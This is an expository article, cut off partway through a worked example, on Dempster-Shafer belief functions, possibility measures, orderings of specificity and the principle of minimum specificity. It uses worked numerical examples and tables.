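# The principle of minimum specificity in reasoning with belief functions and possibility measures

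## How do belief functions and possibility measures describe evidence?

In 1986, the French computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed the principle of minimum specificity, a rule for reasoning under uncertainty. Under this rule, a reasoner should adopt the least informative state of belief compatible with the evidence, to avoid claiming more than it supports. Dubois and Prade stated the rule for two ways of describing evidence, belief functions and possibility measures.

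Belief functions and possibility measures both relax the requirement in probability theory that one unit of belief be divided among single answers to a question. Under that requirement, a detective who knows only that the thief was one of two brothers must split the unit between them, although the evidence doesn't show how. With a belief function, the detective can assign the whole unit to the pair.

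Arthur Dempster published the mathematics of belief functions in 1967 as a method of statistical inference. Glenn Shafer made it a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy sets, introduced possibility theory in 1978. Around the same time, Philippe Smets, who had trained as a physician and then in statistics, was applying belief functions to medical diagnosis, as Shafer recalled in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016). Smets later developed his own version, the transferable belief model.

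### Mass on sets of answers

The evidence concerns a question with a finite list of mutually exclusive answers. Shafer called this list the frame of discernment, usually written Ω. A mass assignment m distributes one unit of belief over the subsets of Ω, and the subsets that receive some of it are called focal sets. The mass m(A) is the part of the belief that supports A but, for lack of better information, no smaller subset of A.

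Let Ω = {a, b, c}, with m({a}) = 0.3, m({b,c}) = 0.5 and m(Ω) = 0.2, numbers taken from Smets (2000), *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*. Shafer explains such numbers by comparing evidence with a coded message. A sender picks a code at random, with known chances, and uses it to encode a message. The receiver sees the message and knows the chances, but does not know which code the sender picked. Suppose the message means "a" under the first code (chance 0.3), "b or c" under the second (0.5), and "a, b or c" under the third (0.2). The receiver's beliefs then have exactly the masses above. Putting 0.5 on {b,c} therefore means judging that one's evidence for "b or c" is as strong as the receiver's.

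Three functions summarise a mass assignment:

- Belief: Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over the non-empty sets B contained in A.
- Plausibility: Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over the sets B that overlap A.
- Commonality: q(A) = Σ m(B), over the sets B that contain A.

| A | m(A) | Bel(A) | Pl(A) | q(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {b} | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| {c} | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| {a,b} | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
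| {a,c} | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| {b,c} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ω | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Only the 0.3 on {a} directly supports a, so Bel({a}) = 0.3. The 0.2 on Ω might also turn out to support a, so Pl({a}) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. When the empty set has no mass, the plausibility of a set is one minus the belief in its complement; here, Pl({a}) = 1 − Bel({b,c}) = 0.5. Unlike probability, belief is not additive, since Bel({b}) and Bel({c}) are both 0 but Bel({b,c}) is 0.5. Commonality has no everyday meaning like those of belief and plausibility, but it makes combination easy.

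Each of the three functions determines the masses. For example, m(Ω) equals Bel(Ω) minus the beliefs in the three pairs plus the beliefs in the three single answers, which gives 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.2. The contour function gives only the plausibilities of the single answers (0.5, 0.7 and 0.7), and these do not determine the masses. Masses of 0.1 on {a}, 0.5 on {b,c}, 0.2 on {a,b} and 0.2 on {a,c} yield the same contour function, but Bel({a}) is then 0.1 instead of 0.3.

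The vacuous assignment represents complete ignorance by putting all the mass on Ω, so every set other than Ω and the empty set has belief 0 and plausibility 1. Smets argues for it with three sheets of paper labelled A, B and C. Each bears a proposition that an agent has not read, and exactly one of the propositions is true. By symmetry, the agent believes each to the same degree, α. The agent also has no more reason to believe "A or B" than to believe C, so "A or B" gets α too. But belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, which is 2α, so α = 0. No probability distribution can give A, B, C and "A or B" the same value.

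Ignorance of this kind is awkward when one has to act. Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, therefore kept two levels apart: a credal level, where people hold beliefs, and a pignistic level (from the Latin for a wager), where they turn beliefs into probabilities in order to decide. The conversion shares each mass equally among the members of its set:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / ( |A| · (1 − m(∅)) ), over the sets A that contain x.

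In the example, a gets 0.3 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.367, while b and c each get 0.5/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.317. So a is the best single bet, although it is the least plausible single answer.

Smets derives equal sharing from a set of requirements, not from the old habit of treating ignorance as equal chances. The main requirement is linearity. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two friends will visit You tonight, and You want to buy the right drink. You can work out betting probabilities for each friend and average them, or average Your beliefs first and convert the result. Linearity requires both methods to give the same answer. Equal sharing is the only conversion that meets this requirement, is unaffected by relabelling the answers, and gives impossible answers zero probability. However, merging b and c into a single answer raises the betting probability of a from 0.367 to 0.3 + 0.2/2 = 0.4, though Bel({a})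 has not changed. Smets accepts this odd result because he thinks bets, unlike beliefs, depend on which options are on offer.

### Nested sets and possibility

Suppose the mass of 0.5 were assigned to {a,b} instead of {b,c}. The focal sets {a}, {a,b} and Ω would then be nested, and Shafer calls such an assignment consonant. The answer a belongs to all three sets, b to the last two, and c only to Ω, so the contour function is 1 at a, 0.7 at b and 0.2 at c.

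For a nested assignment the contour function is enough. Pick any set A, and in it the answer that appears earliest in the nest. Every focal set that overlaps A must contain that answer, so the plausibility of A is the plausibility of its most plausible member:

Pl(A) = max π(x), over x in A, where π(x) = Pl({x}).

It follows that Pl(A ∪ B) = max(Pl(A), Pl(B)), which is the defining property of a possibility measure, written Π, with possibility distribution π. If π(x) = 0, x is impossible. If π(x) = 1, x is fully possible, and several answers can have this value at once. If π is 1 everywhere, the assignment is vacuous. Belief becomes necessity, N(A) = 1 − Π(not A). In the nested example, N({a,b}) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the sum of the masses 0.3 and 0.5.

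The way back is just as short. Dubois and Prade, in *A Set-Theoretic View of Belief Functions*, order the answers so that 1 = π₁ ≥ π₂ ≥ … ≥ πₙ, set πₙ₊₁ = 0, and let Aᵢ be the set of the first i answers. Then

m(Aᵢ) = πᵢ − πᵢ₊₁.

From 1, 0.7 and 0.2 this returns 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {a,b} and 0.2 on Ω.

The original example fails the test because Pl({a,b}) = 1, while neither a nor b has plausibility above 0.7. Its contour function also never reaches 1, which Dubois and Prade note happens exactly when the focal sets have no member in common, as with {a} and {b,c}. Ordinary probability is the opposite extreme from possibility because all its focal sets are single answers, so Bel and Pl are equal. Dubois and Prade describe probability as fitting evidence that is precise but scattered, and possibility as fitting evidence that is imprecise but coherent. Most bodies of evidence, including the one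 with {a} and {b,c}, fit neither description.

### Combining two bodies of evidence

A second source now reports on the same question, with m₂({a,b}) = 0.5 and m₂(Ω) = 0.5. The conjunctive rule takes every pair of focal sets, one from each source, multiplies their masses and places the product on the intersection:

m₁₂(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over the pairs with B ∩ C = A.

| | {a}: 0.3 | {b,c}: 0.5 | Ω: 0.2 |
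|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b}: 0.5 | {a}: 0.15 | {b}: 0.25 | {a,b}: 0.10 |
| Ω: 0.5 | {a}: 0.15 | {b,c}: 0.25 | Ω: 0.10 |

Adding up the cells gives masses of 0.3 on {a}, 0.25 on {b}, 0.25 on {b,c}, 0.1 on {a,b} and 0.1 on Ω. The best single bet has shifted from a to b, which now has a betting probability of about 0.458.

A shortcut under this rule is to multiply the commonalities of the two sources. For {b,c} they are 0.7 and 0.5, and their product, 0.35, equals the new mass on {b,c} plus the new mass on Ω. A single answer's commonality equals its plausibility, so the contour functions multiply as well.

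Combining two possibility measures with this operation does not always produce another possibility measure. For example, one source might put 0.5 on {a,b} and 0.5 on Ω, and another might put 0.5 on {b,c} and 0.5 on Ω. Each source's sets are nested, but the result puts 0.25 on each of {b}, {a,b}, {b,c} and Ω, and {a,b} and {b,c} are not nested. Possibility theory has its own combination rules, such as taking the smaller of the two possibility degrees for each answer.

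No pair of sets in the table was disjoint. Suppose instead that the second source puts its 0.5 on {a}. The pair {b,c} and {a} has an empty intersection, so 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 lands on the empty set. This amount is the conflict between the sources. The remaining masses are 0.4 on {a}, 0.25 on {b,c} and 0.1 on Ω. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest to a total of one:

m(A) = m₁₂(A) / (1 − m₁₂(∅)), for every non-empty A.

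Here that means dividing by 0.75, which gives about 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. Both rules assume that the sources are independent. Whether anything beyond that assumption justifies multiplying the masses is a separate question.

### Bounds on a probability, or degrees of support

People have interpreted these numbers in two different ways. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, started with an ordinary probability on one space and a mapping from each of its points to a set of answers in another. Belief and plausibility are then the lowest and highest probabilities that a set of answers could have. His 1968 paper, reprinted in Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007), illustrates this with a map. Only 80% of the map is visible, and 30% of the visible part is water. The probability that a random point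 on the map is in water is therefore at least 0.24, and it rises to 0.44 if all the hidden part is water.

On this reading, the three-answer example describes the family of probability distributions obtained by dividing each mass among the members of its set in every possible way. The probability of a can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and that of b anything from 0 to 0.7. The extreme distributions come from ranking the answers and giving each mass entirely to the highest-ranked member of its set. The six possible rankings produce four different distributions over (a, b, c): (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.7). The last two each arise from two rankings, and the average over all six rankings is the betting distribution, (0.367, 0.317, 0.317).

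Shafer and Smets interpret Bel(A) as the degree to which the evidence supports A, without assuming that an unknown true probability exists. In Smets's example, a witness who is 70% reliable testifies that a killer is male. With even prior odds, the probability that the killer is male is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Smets assigns a belief of 0.7 because the testimony doesn't justify the other 0.15.

The choice of reading affects the numbers only once new evidence arrives. Suppose we learn that c is false. Dempster's rule moves each mass to what remains of its set, giving 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b} and 0.2 on {a,b}, so a lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Someone who reads the masses as a family of probability distributions instead conditions each distribution in the ordinary way. The distribution (0.5, 0, 0.5) then makes a certain, and the range for a runs from 0.3 to 1. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief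 Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, a paper written in 1990, objected to interpreting belief as a lower bound and then updating it by Dempster's rule without explaining why.

Dempster accepted an unknown probability and still updated by moving masses. This requires the probabilities on the first space to stay the same when evidence about the second arrives, an assumption the philosopher Isaac Levi criticized. Smets tests it with an example of a camp with three posts. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random. The first always goes to post 1 or 2, the second may go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. A spy then sees that post 2 is empty. In the transferable belief model, the first and third soldiers now both imply post 1, so belief in post 1 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. A Bayesian would object that an empty post 2 makes the second soldier likelier than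 the first, who would have been there more often. But this objection assumes frequencies for the soldiers' choices, and the example includes none. Smets grants that Levi is right if such probabilities exist, so they disagree about whether one must assume that they do.

Shafer's position is less clear than Smets's. He considers the lower-bound reading a different theory, which Peter Walley later developed as imprecise probability. Yet his own scale of random codes uses chances. In their foreword to Yager and Liu's volume, Dempster and Shafer also describe the theory of belief functions as a way of using probability, and they regret Smets's attempts to separate it from probability.

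### Mass on the empty set

Shafer's 1976 theory allows no mass on the empty set, but Smets allows it. If a turns out to be false in the first example, the 0.3 on {a} supports none of the remaining possibilities, and the other masses all move to {b,c}. Smets then assigns 0.7 to {b,c} and 0.3 to the empty set, whereas Dempster's rule assigns 1 to {b,c}.

*The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets 2013, dating from 1992) gives two arguments. One is that plausibility is the most support a set could ever come to have, so Pl({b,c}), which was 0.7 before the new information, cannot rise to 1 after it. Smets concedes that this argument depends on his definition of plausibility.

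His other argument uses a random device that picks one of two belief states. Averaging the two states and then conditioning should give the same result as conditioning each and then averaging. Normalisation can violate this requirement. Suppose a fair coin chooses between certainty of b and an even split between a and c, and a is then ruled out. Averaging first and normalising afterwards gives b 2/3, while the reverse order gives it 1/2. Without normalisation, both orders give 0.5 to b, 0.25 to c and 0.25 to the empty set. A Bayesian can reply that learning a is false is also evidence about how the coin fell, and makes certainty of b twice as likely as the even split. With those weights, conditioning first also gives b 2/3. The argument therefore persuades only those who already refuse to revise the chances of the device, which is the same issue as in the dispute with Levi.

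Smets's stronger reason for dropping normalisation may be practical. Mass on the empty set measures how far the evidence contradicts itself, and rescaling removes this information. He traced his decision to a 1980 conversation with Zadeh and Ronald Yager, and to Zadeh's counterexamples in which rescaling hides a severe conflict. *About Updating* (2013) also notes that the unnormalised rule always gives a result, while the normalised rule is undefined when the new information has plausibility zero.

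The empty set can also stand for answers that the frame omits. Dubois and Prade give the example of the age of a person's car when the person may not own one. *Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) instead defends removing the mass from the empty set, on the grounds that this mass shows only that some earlier observation was unreliable and that keeping it would weaken belief in the observations that remain consistent.

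Smets's rule and Dempster's rule lead to the same betting probabilities. Smets's conversion formula divides by 1 − m(∅), so b and c each get 0.35/0.7 = 0.5, as they would under Dempster's rule, and the two agree for any number of combined sources. Smets's rule also keeps m(∅) = 0.3, which indicates a contradiction in the evidence, while Dempster's rule discards it.

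## What makes one body of evidence less specific than another?

Plain sets are easy to compare. Someone who knows that x is in {1,2} knows more than someone who knows only that x is in {1,2,3}, because the smaller set rules out 3. As mass assignments, each puts all its mass on one set, and the functions from the previous section all rank them the same way. The evidence for {1,2} gives a lower plausibility to {3} (0 instead of 1), a higher belief to {1,2} (1 instead of 0) and a lower commonality to {1,3} (0 instead of 1). Destercke and Dubois (2011), in *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, note that for plain sets, comparing any one of these functions over all sets of answers is equivalent to checking set inclusion.

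When mass is spread over several sets, the comparisons can disagree, and two of them can even give opposite rankings. A rule that selects the least specific belief state therefore depends on which comparison one uses.

### Five orderings

Dubois and Prade set out four ways of extending set inclusion to mass assignments in their 1986 paper, *A Set-Theoretic View of Belief Functions*. Destercke and Dubois add a weaker one that looks only at the contour function. In each case, m is at least as committed (that is, at least as specific) as m′ under the following condition:

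- Plausibility ordering: Pl(A) ≤ Pl′(A) for every set A.
- Commonality ordering: q(A) ≤ q′(A) for every set A.
- Joint ordering: both of these conditions hold.
- Specialisation: m can be reached from m′ by moving the mass of each focal set only to its own subsets.
- Contour ordering: π(x) ≤ π′(x) for every single answer x.

The plausibility ordering has the most direct meaning. If the empty set has no mass, lower plausibility for every set is equivalent to higher belief for every set, because Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). So if m is at least as specific as m′ in this ordering, the interval from Bel(A) to Pl(A) under m lies inside the interval under m′. If we read masses as bounds on an unknown probability, every distribution compatible with m is also compatible with m′.

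Specialisation compares the masses directly. Formally, m specialises m′ if there are shares S(A,B) such that

m(A) = Σ S(A,B) · m′(B), over the sets B that contain A,

where S(A,B) is the proportion of B's mass that goes to A, and the shares leaving each B add up to one. Dubois and Prade credit this definition to Ronald Yager and call it strong inclusion. One can picture the mass as flowing downhill, from sets to their subsets.

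The conjunctive rule always produces a specialisation of both sources. For example, in the first combination in the previous section, half of the first source's mass on {b,c} moved to {b}, and half of its mass on Ω moved to {a,b}.

Dempster's rescaling can undo this. When the second source put 0.5 on {a} instead, rescaling raised the plausibility of a to 0.533 + 0.133 ≈ 0.667, from 0.5 under the first source alone. The result is then not more committed than the first source under any of the five orderings.

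The vacuous assignment is the least committed under all these orderings. Which assignments are most committed depends on whether one allows mass on the empty set. If so, the most committed assignment is total contradiction, with all the mass on the empty set. If not, nothing is more committed than a probability distribution under the plausibility ordering or specialisation. Every distribution compatible with m′, including the betting distribution, is a specialisation of m′, because one obtains it by moving all the mass to single answers.

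### Which orderings imply which

Specialisation implies the joint ordering, because moving mass from a set to one of its subsets cannot raise any set's plausibility or commonality. The subset intersects no set that the original didn't intersect, and contains no set that the original didn't contain. The joint ordering by definition implies both the plausibility and the commonality orderings. Each of those implies the contour ordering, because the contour function gives the plausibility of each single answer, which equals its commonality.

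None of these implications can be reversed. Dubois and Prade show the gap between the joint ordering and specialisation with an example on five answers:

| m | m′ |
|---|---|
| {a,b}: 0.3 | {a,b,c}: 0.4 |
| {a,c}: 0.3 | {a,b,d}: 0.3 |
| {c,d}: 0.3 | {a,c,d}: 0.2 |
| {e}: 0.1 | {c,d,e}: 0.1 |

Every plausibility and every commonality under m is at most its value under m′, but no flow leads from m′ to m. The set {e} must receive 0.1, which can come only from {c,d,e} and uses up that set's mass. The set {c,d} must receive 0.3, but the only other set that contains it is {a,c,d}, which has mass 0.2.

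The contour ordering is the weakest because it compares assignments only on single answers. It can rank two different assignments as equally committed, which the other four orderings never do. For example, it ranks the two assignments in the previous section as equally committed because they share the contour function 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7.

### Nested evidence

For consonant evidence, all five orderings coincide. The plausibility of a set is then the largest value of π among its members, and its commonality is the smallest. If π(x) ≤ π′(x) for every x, then neither value is higher under π than under π′ for any set, so the plausibility and commonality orderings follow.

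Specialisation also follows, though proving it takes a little more work. Dubois and Prade treat the masses as flows in a network, but one can also slice the two distributions at every level between 0 and 1. Each slice contains the answers whose possibility is at least that level. The slice of π is always inside the slice of π′, so the mass at that level only has to move to a subset.

The nested example from the previous section has the distribution π = (1, 0.7, 0.2) over (a, b, c), and π′ = (1, 0.8, 0.5) is less committed than π.

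| Level | Set under π′ | Set under π | Mass moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Ω | Ω | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Ω | {a,b} | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | {a,b} | {a,b} | 0.2 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | {a,b} | {a} | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | {a} | {a} | 0.2 |

The column for π sums to 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {a,b} and 0.2 on Ω, as it should. The column for π′ sums to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

In possibility theory, "more specific" has one meaning: π is more specific than π′ if it is nowhere higher and somewhere lower. Some distributions still cannot be ranked, such as (1, 0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0.2, 0.5). An ordering of belief functions based on the weights in Smets's canonical decomposition is stricter than specialisation and does not reduce to the possibilistic comparison even for nested evidence.

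### Two opposite rankings

Outside the consonant case, the plausibility and commonality orderings can rank two bodies of evidence in opposite orders. Destercke and Dubois give an example with three possible answers. The assignment m₁ puts 0.5 on {v2} and 0.5 on {v1,v2,v3}, and m₂ puts 0.5 on {v2,v3} and 0.5 on {v1,v2}.

| Set | Pl₁ | Pl₂ | q₁ | q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v1} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
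| {v2} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {v3} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {v1,v2} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {v2,v3} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {v1,v3} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ω | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

m₁ and m₂ have the same contour function. By plausibility, m₁ is more committed, because it gives {v1,v3} a plausibility of only 0.5 (equivalently, it gives v2 a belief of 0.5, where m₂ gives it none). But m₁ is less committed by commonality, because it gives {v1,v3} and Ω higher commonality than m₂ does. Specialisation does not order them. It can move mass only from a set to its subsets, so m₂ cannot supply the mass that m₁ has on Ω, and the 0.5 that m₁ has on Ω is not enough to fill both of m₂'s pairs.

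Two informants might be asked a question with three possible answers. One gives the exact answer half the time and otherwise says nothing useful. The other always rules out exactly one of the two wrong answers. It isn't obvious which of them is more informative.

The conflict comes from moving equal amounts of mass from two sets A and B, one to A ∩ B and the other to A ∪ B. An answer in both A and B is also in both new sets, and an answer in only one of them is only in the union, so the contour function stays the same. But a set of answers can overlap both A and B yet miss A ∩ B, so some plausibilities may fall. A set can also fit inside A ∪ B without fitting inside A or B, so some commonalities may rise. This shift turns m₂ into m₁. In reverse, it accounts for the difference between the previous section's two assignments with the same contour function, where 0.2 on {a,b} and 0.2 on {a,c}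 replaced 0.2 on {a} and 0.2 on Ω.

The 1986 paper gives a more general version of the example. With k below one half, m puts 1 − k on {a} and k on Ω, and m′ puts k on {a,b} and 1 − k on {a,c}. The plausibility ordering again ranks m as more committed, but the commonality ordering no longer ranks the two. If k = 0.4, the commonality of {c} is 0.4 under m and 0.6 under m′, while that of {b,c} is 0.4 under m and 0 under m′.

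### Alternatives and actual values

Dubois and Prade explain the split by distinguishing two uses of a set. Its members can be alternatives, as in "John is tall", which restricts John's height to a range of numbers, only one of which is right. They can also all be actual values, as in "John stayed in Paris from 1980 to 1984", which gives a set of five years, and John was there in each of them.

A smaller set is more informative when its elements are alternatives, only one of which is true, but a larger set is more informative when its elements are all actual values. For example, if we know that John was there from 1980 to 1984, we can infer that he was there in 1981 and 1982, but if we know only that he was there from 1981 to 1982, we can infer nothing about 1984.

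Support also depends on whether the focal sets contain alternatives or actual values. If they contain alternatives, the support for "x is in A" is Bel(A), the total mass of the focal sets inside A. If they contain actual values, the support for "John was there in every year of A" is the commonality q(A), the total mass of the focal sets that contain A. Commonality had no everyday meaning in the previous section, but here it measures support, as belief does for alternatives.

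Taking complements turns one reading into the other. If x has four possible values, knowing that x is in {1,2} is the same as knowing that x is neither 3 nor 4, and {3,4} is then a set of actual values, those that x certainly does not take. If we replace every focal set with its complement, the belief in A becomes the commonality of the complement of A. In the previous section's first example, Bel({b,c}) = 0.5. The complementary masses are 0.3 on {b,c}, 0.5 on {a} and 0.2 on the empty set, so the commonality of {a} is also 0.5. Comparing two assignments by plausibility is therefore the same as comparing their complements by commonality, with the direction reversed.

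Dubois and Prade conclude that the plausibility ordering makes sense only for alternatives and the commonality ordering only for actual values. On that view, m₁ is the more informative in the example with v1, v2 and v3 if the question has exactly one right answer.

Later authors have nonetheless compared alternatives by commonality. Destercke and Dubois describe the commonality of A as the mass that could still be reallocated to A from the sets that contain it, so a high value is a sign that belief is not yet committed to specific sets. They consider this ordering more natural in the transferable belief model, where masses are not bounds on a probability. By this standard m₁ is less informative than m₂, because half of m₁'s mass is on Ω and could still move to any subset, while m₂ has no mass on Ω.

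The 1986 restriction looks too strict, since the commonality ordering ranks plain sets of alternatives correctly and combining evidence by the conjunctive rule never raises a commonality. But the commonality ordering lacks an interpretation as direct as that of the plausibility ordering, under which the more committed assignment gives every proposition at least as much support as the other does. Specialisation avoids the dispute by requiring that the more committed assignment be obtainable by narrowing down the other, but it leaves more pairs of assignments unranked.

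### Three numerical indices

Each of the five orderings leaves some pairs unranked. Two different probability distributions, for example, can never be ranked by plausibility: both add up to one, so a distribution that is lower for one answer must be higher for another. A numerical index avoids the problem by giving every assignment a score. Three are in common use, and for evidence with no mass on the empty set they are:

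- Yager's specificity: S(m) = Σ m(A) / |A|
- Nonspecificity: N(m) = Σ m(A) · log₂|A|
- Expected cardinality: C(m) = Σ m(A) · |A|

A high value of S means specific evidence, and a high value of N or C means the opposite.

Yager's *Entropy and Specificity in a Mathematical Theory of Evidence* extends his earlier specificity index, S, from possibility distributions to belief functions. If we learned the correct focal set and then guessed at random among its members, S would be our average chance of guessing correctly. With n possible answers, S ranges from 1/n for vacuous evidence to 1 for any probability distribution.

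A fair coin gets the maximum score because the index measures only how small the focal sets are, and the coin's masses are all on single answers. Yager therefore paired the index with an entropy, −Σ m(A) ln Pl(A), that measures how far the focal sets contradict each other. Only certainty has a specificity of 1 and an entropy of 0. The entropy can't distinguish m₁ from m₂, since it is zero whenever every two focal sets overlap. Yager illustrates this with an example that has the same masses as m₂.

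Nonspecificity, which Dubois and Prade proposed in the mid-1980s, is based on Ralph Hartley's 1928 measure of information. For a set of eight possible answers, Hartley's measure is log₂ 8 = 3, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick one out. Nonspecificity is the average of this measure over the focal sets, weighted by their masses. It is 0 for a probability distribution and log₂ n for vacuous evidence about n possible answers.

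Expected cardinality is the average size of the focal sets, weighted by their masses. It equals the sum of the plausibilities of the single answers, because a focal set of three answers adds its mass to the plausibility of each of the three. It therefore depends only on the contour function, which gives the plausibility of each single answer.

| | m₁ | m₂ | More specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yager's specificity | 0.5/1 + 0.5/3 ≈ 0.67 | 0.5/2 + 0.5/2 = 0.5 | m₁ |
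| Nonspecificity | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.585 ≈ 0.79 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | m₁ |
| Expected cardinality | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | neither |

Yager's specificity and nonspecificity side with the plausibility ordering here, and this is no accident. On a frame of three answers, let B₁ be the sum of the beliefs in the three single answers and B₂ the sum of the beliefs in the three pairs. The indices can then be rewritten as:

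S = 0.333 + 0.333 B₁ + 0.167 B₂

N = 1.585 − 0.415 B₁ − 0.585 B₂

C = 3 − B₂

Both assignments have B₂ = 1 and differ only in B₁, which is 0.5 for m₁ and 0 for m₂. Extra belief in a set never lowers S or raises N or C. So if one assignment gives every set at least as much belief as another does, none of the three indices can rank it as less specific. Expected cardinality gives no weight to beliefs in single answers, so it is the same for m₁ and m₂.

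Abellán and Moral (1999), in *A Non-specificity Measure for Convex Sets of Probability Distributions*, proved that on a frame of any size, nonspecificity can't rise when the family of compatible distributions shrinks. They lower the belief in one set A and leave the other beliefs unchanged. Nonspecificity then changes by an alternating sum of logarithms of the sizes of the sets that contain A, and the shape of the logarithm guarantees that it never falls. Lowering the beliefs one after another leads from the more committed assignment to the less committed one. The same argument works for Yager's index, with 1/|A| in place of the logarithm and the direction reversed.

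An index respects an ordering if it never reverses the ordering's ranking of two assignments, and it gives equal scores to assignments that the ordering treats as equal.

| Ordering | Yager's specificity | Nonspecificity | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | yes | yes | yes |
| Plausibility | yes | yes | yes |
| Commonality | no | no | yes |
| Contour | no | no | yes |

The pair m₁ and m₂ accounts for all four failures. The commonality ordering ranks m₂ as more specific and the contour ordering ranks the two as equal, but Yager's index and nonspecificity both rank m₁ as more specific. All three indices are also consistent with the joint ordering, because it includes the plausibility ordering. The orderings coincide for nested evidence, so these failures do not occur there.

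Destercke and Dubois prefer expected cardinality because it fits the contour function, which possibility theory uses. Expected cardinality is consistent with every ordering in the table, but only because it omits any information that the contour function omits.

Smets proposed a commonality-based index that sums −log q(A) over all sets, so lower commonalities mean more information. With base-2 logarithms, m₁ scores 6 because six sets have a commonality of 0.5. But m₂ has no finite score, because its commonality for Ω is zero.

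A nonspecificity index also compares assignments that plausibility cannot order. Abellán and Moral compare an assignment that puts all its mass on {x1,x2} with one that puts a third on each pair out of three answers. The first excludes x3 and the second excludes nothing, but both have a nonspecificity of one yes-or-no question. Plausibility does not order them because x3 is more plausible under the second assignment and x1 under the first.

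In *Measuring inconsistency in evidence theory*, Jousselme (2025) counts about fifty measures of total uncertainty proposed over more than forty years. These measures combine nonspecificity with internal conflict. They are usually required to rise as evidence becomes less committed, but researchers have used different orderings to define "less committed". *Entropy and monotonicity in artificial intelligence* attributes the main differences between information measures to these different orderings. Even measures that respect the same ordering can rank two bodies of evidence in opposite ways if the ordering leaves that pair unranked.

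## What does the principle of minimum specificity say?

The principle of minimum specificity is to choose the least specific belief function that fits the degrees of belief an expert has given. Dubois and Prade proposed it in 1986 in *The principle of minimum specificity as a basis for evidential reasoning*. Experts rarely state a belief for every set of answers. Ten possible answers form 1,023 non-empty sets, and an expert may give a degree of belief for only two or three. Many belief functions usually agree with those few numbers, but reasoning with belief functions requires a single complete one.

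Moral and de Campos (2013), in *Partially Specified Belief Functions*, a paper dating from 1993, write the rule as a calculation. Suppose we know the beliefs Bel(A₁) = a₁, …, Bel(Aₙ) = aₙ. We then look for the masses that

minimise Σ m(A) / |A|, over the non-empty sets A,

under these constraints:

- for each known set Aᵢ, the masses of the non-empty sets contained in Aᵢ add up to aᵢ;
- all the masses add up to 1;
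- no mass is negative.

The sum to minimise is Yager's specificity index. Both the index and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown masses, so this is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. The difficulty is its size, because each non-empty set of answers adds one unknown, and twenty answers give more than a million. Most of these unknowns turn out to be unnecessary.

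### Earlier ideas behind the rule

Zadeh's entailment principle allows us to weaken a statement. If x is in A, then x is also in any set that contains A, so someone who knows that a parcel will come on Tuesday or Wednesday can safely say that it will come between Monday and Friday. The principle doesn't settle how far to weaken the statement, since "some day" is even safer. In Dubois and Prade's rule, the stated beliefs limit how far we can go.

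Dubois and Prade point out that for the sets of actual values described in the previous section, a larger set entails a smaller one, rather than the reverse. Minimising Yager's index favours large sets, so it is cautious only for questions with a single right answer.

Yager first computed his index from a possibility distribution. At each level between 0 and 1, he counted the answers whose possibility is at least that level, then averaged the reciprocal of the count over all levels. For π = (1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2), the index is 0.2/4 + 0.3/3 + 0.2/2 + 0.3/1 = 0.55, where the numerators are the masses of the nested focal sets. Only the vacuous assignment has the lowest possible index, so if the expert states no beliefs, the linear programme returns that assignment, which represents complete ignorance.

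The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a similar rule for probability theory in 1957: among the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, choose the one with the highest entropy. *Combination of Evidence Using the Principle of Minimum Information Gain* (2013) extends this rule to the combination of belief functions. Moral and de Campos note the similarity to minimum specificity, but the two rules give different results. For three answers and no constraints, maximum entropy gives each answer a probability of 1/3, which has the highest possible score on Yager's index.

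### A case to solve by hand

Let U = {u1, u2, u3}, and suppose we know only that Bel({u1,u2}) = 0.5. Half of the mass must then lie on subsets of {u1,u2}, and the other half on sets that are not subsets of it. Larger sets are less specific, so the least specific solution puts each half on the largest set allowed, which gives 0.5 to {u1,u2} and 0.5 to U.

Two overlapping sets take more work. Moral and de Campos give this example:

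Bel({u1,u2}) = 0.6 and Bel({u2,u3}) = 0.7.

There are seven unknown masses, one for each non-empty set.

1. Enlarge the focal sets wherever the constraints permit. Any mass on {u1} can move to {u1,u2} without changing either stated belief. In the same way, mass on {u3} can move to {u2,u3}, and mass on {u1,u3} can move to U. Each move lowers the index, so the solution has no mass on {u1}, {u3} or {u1,u3}.
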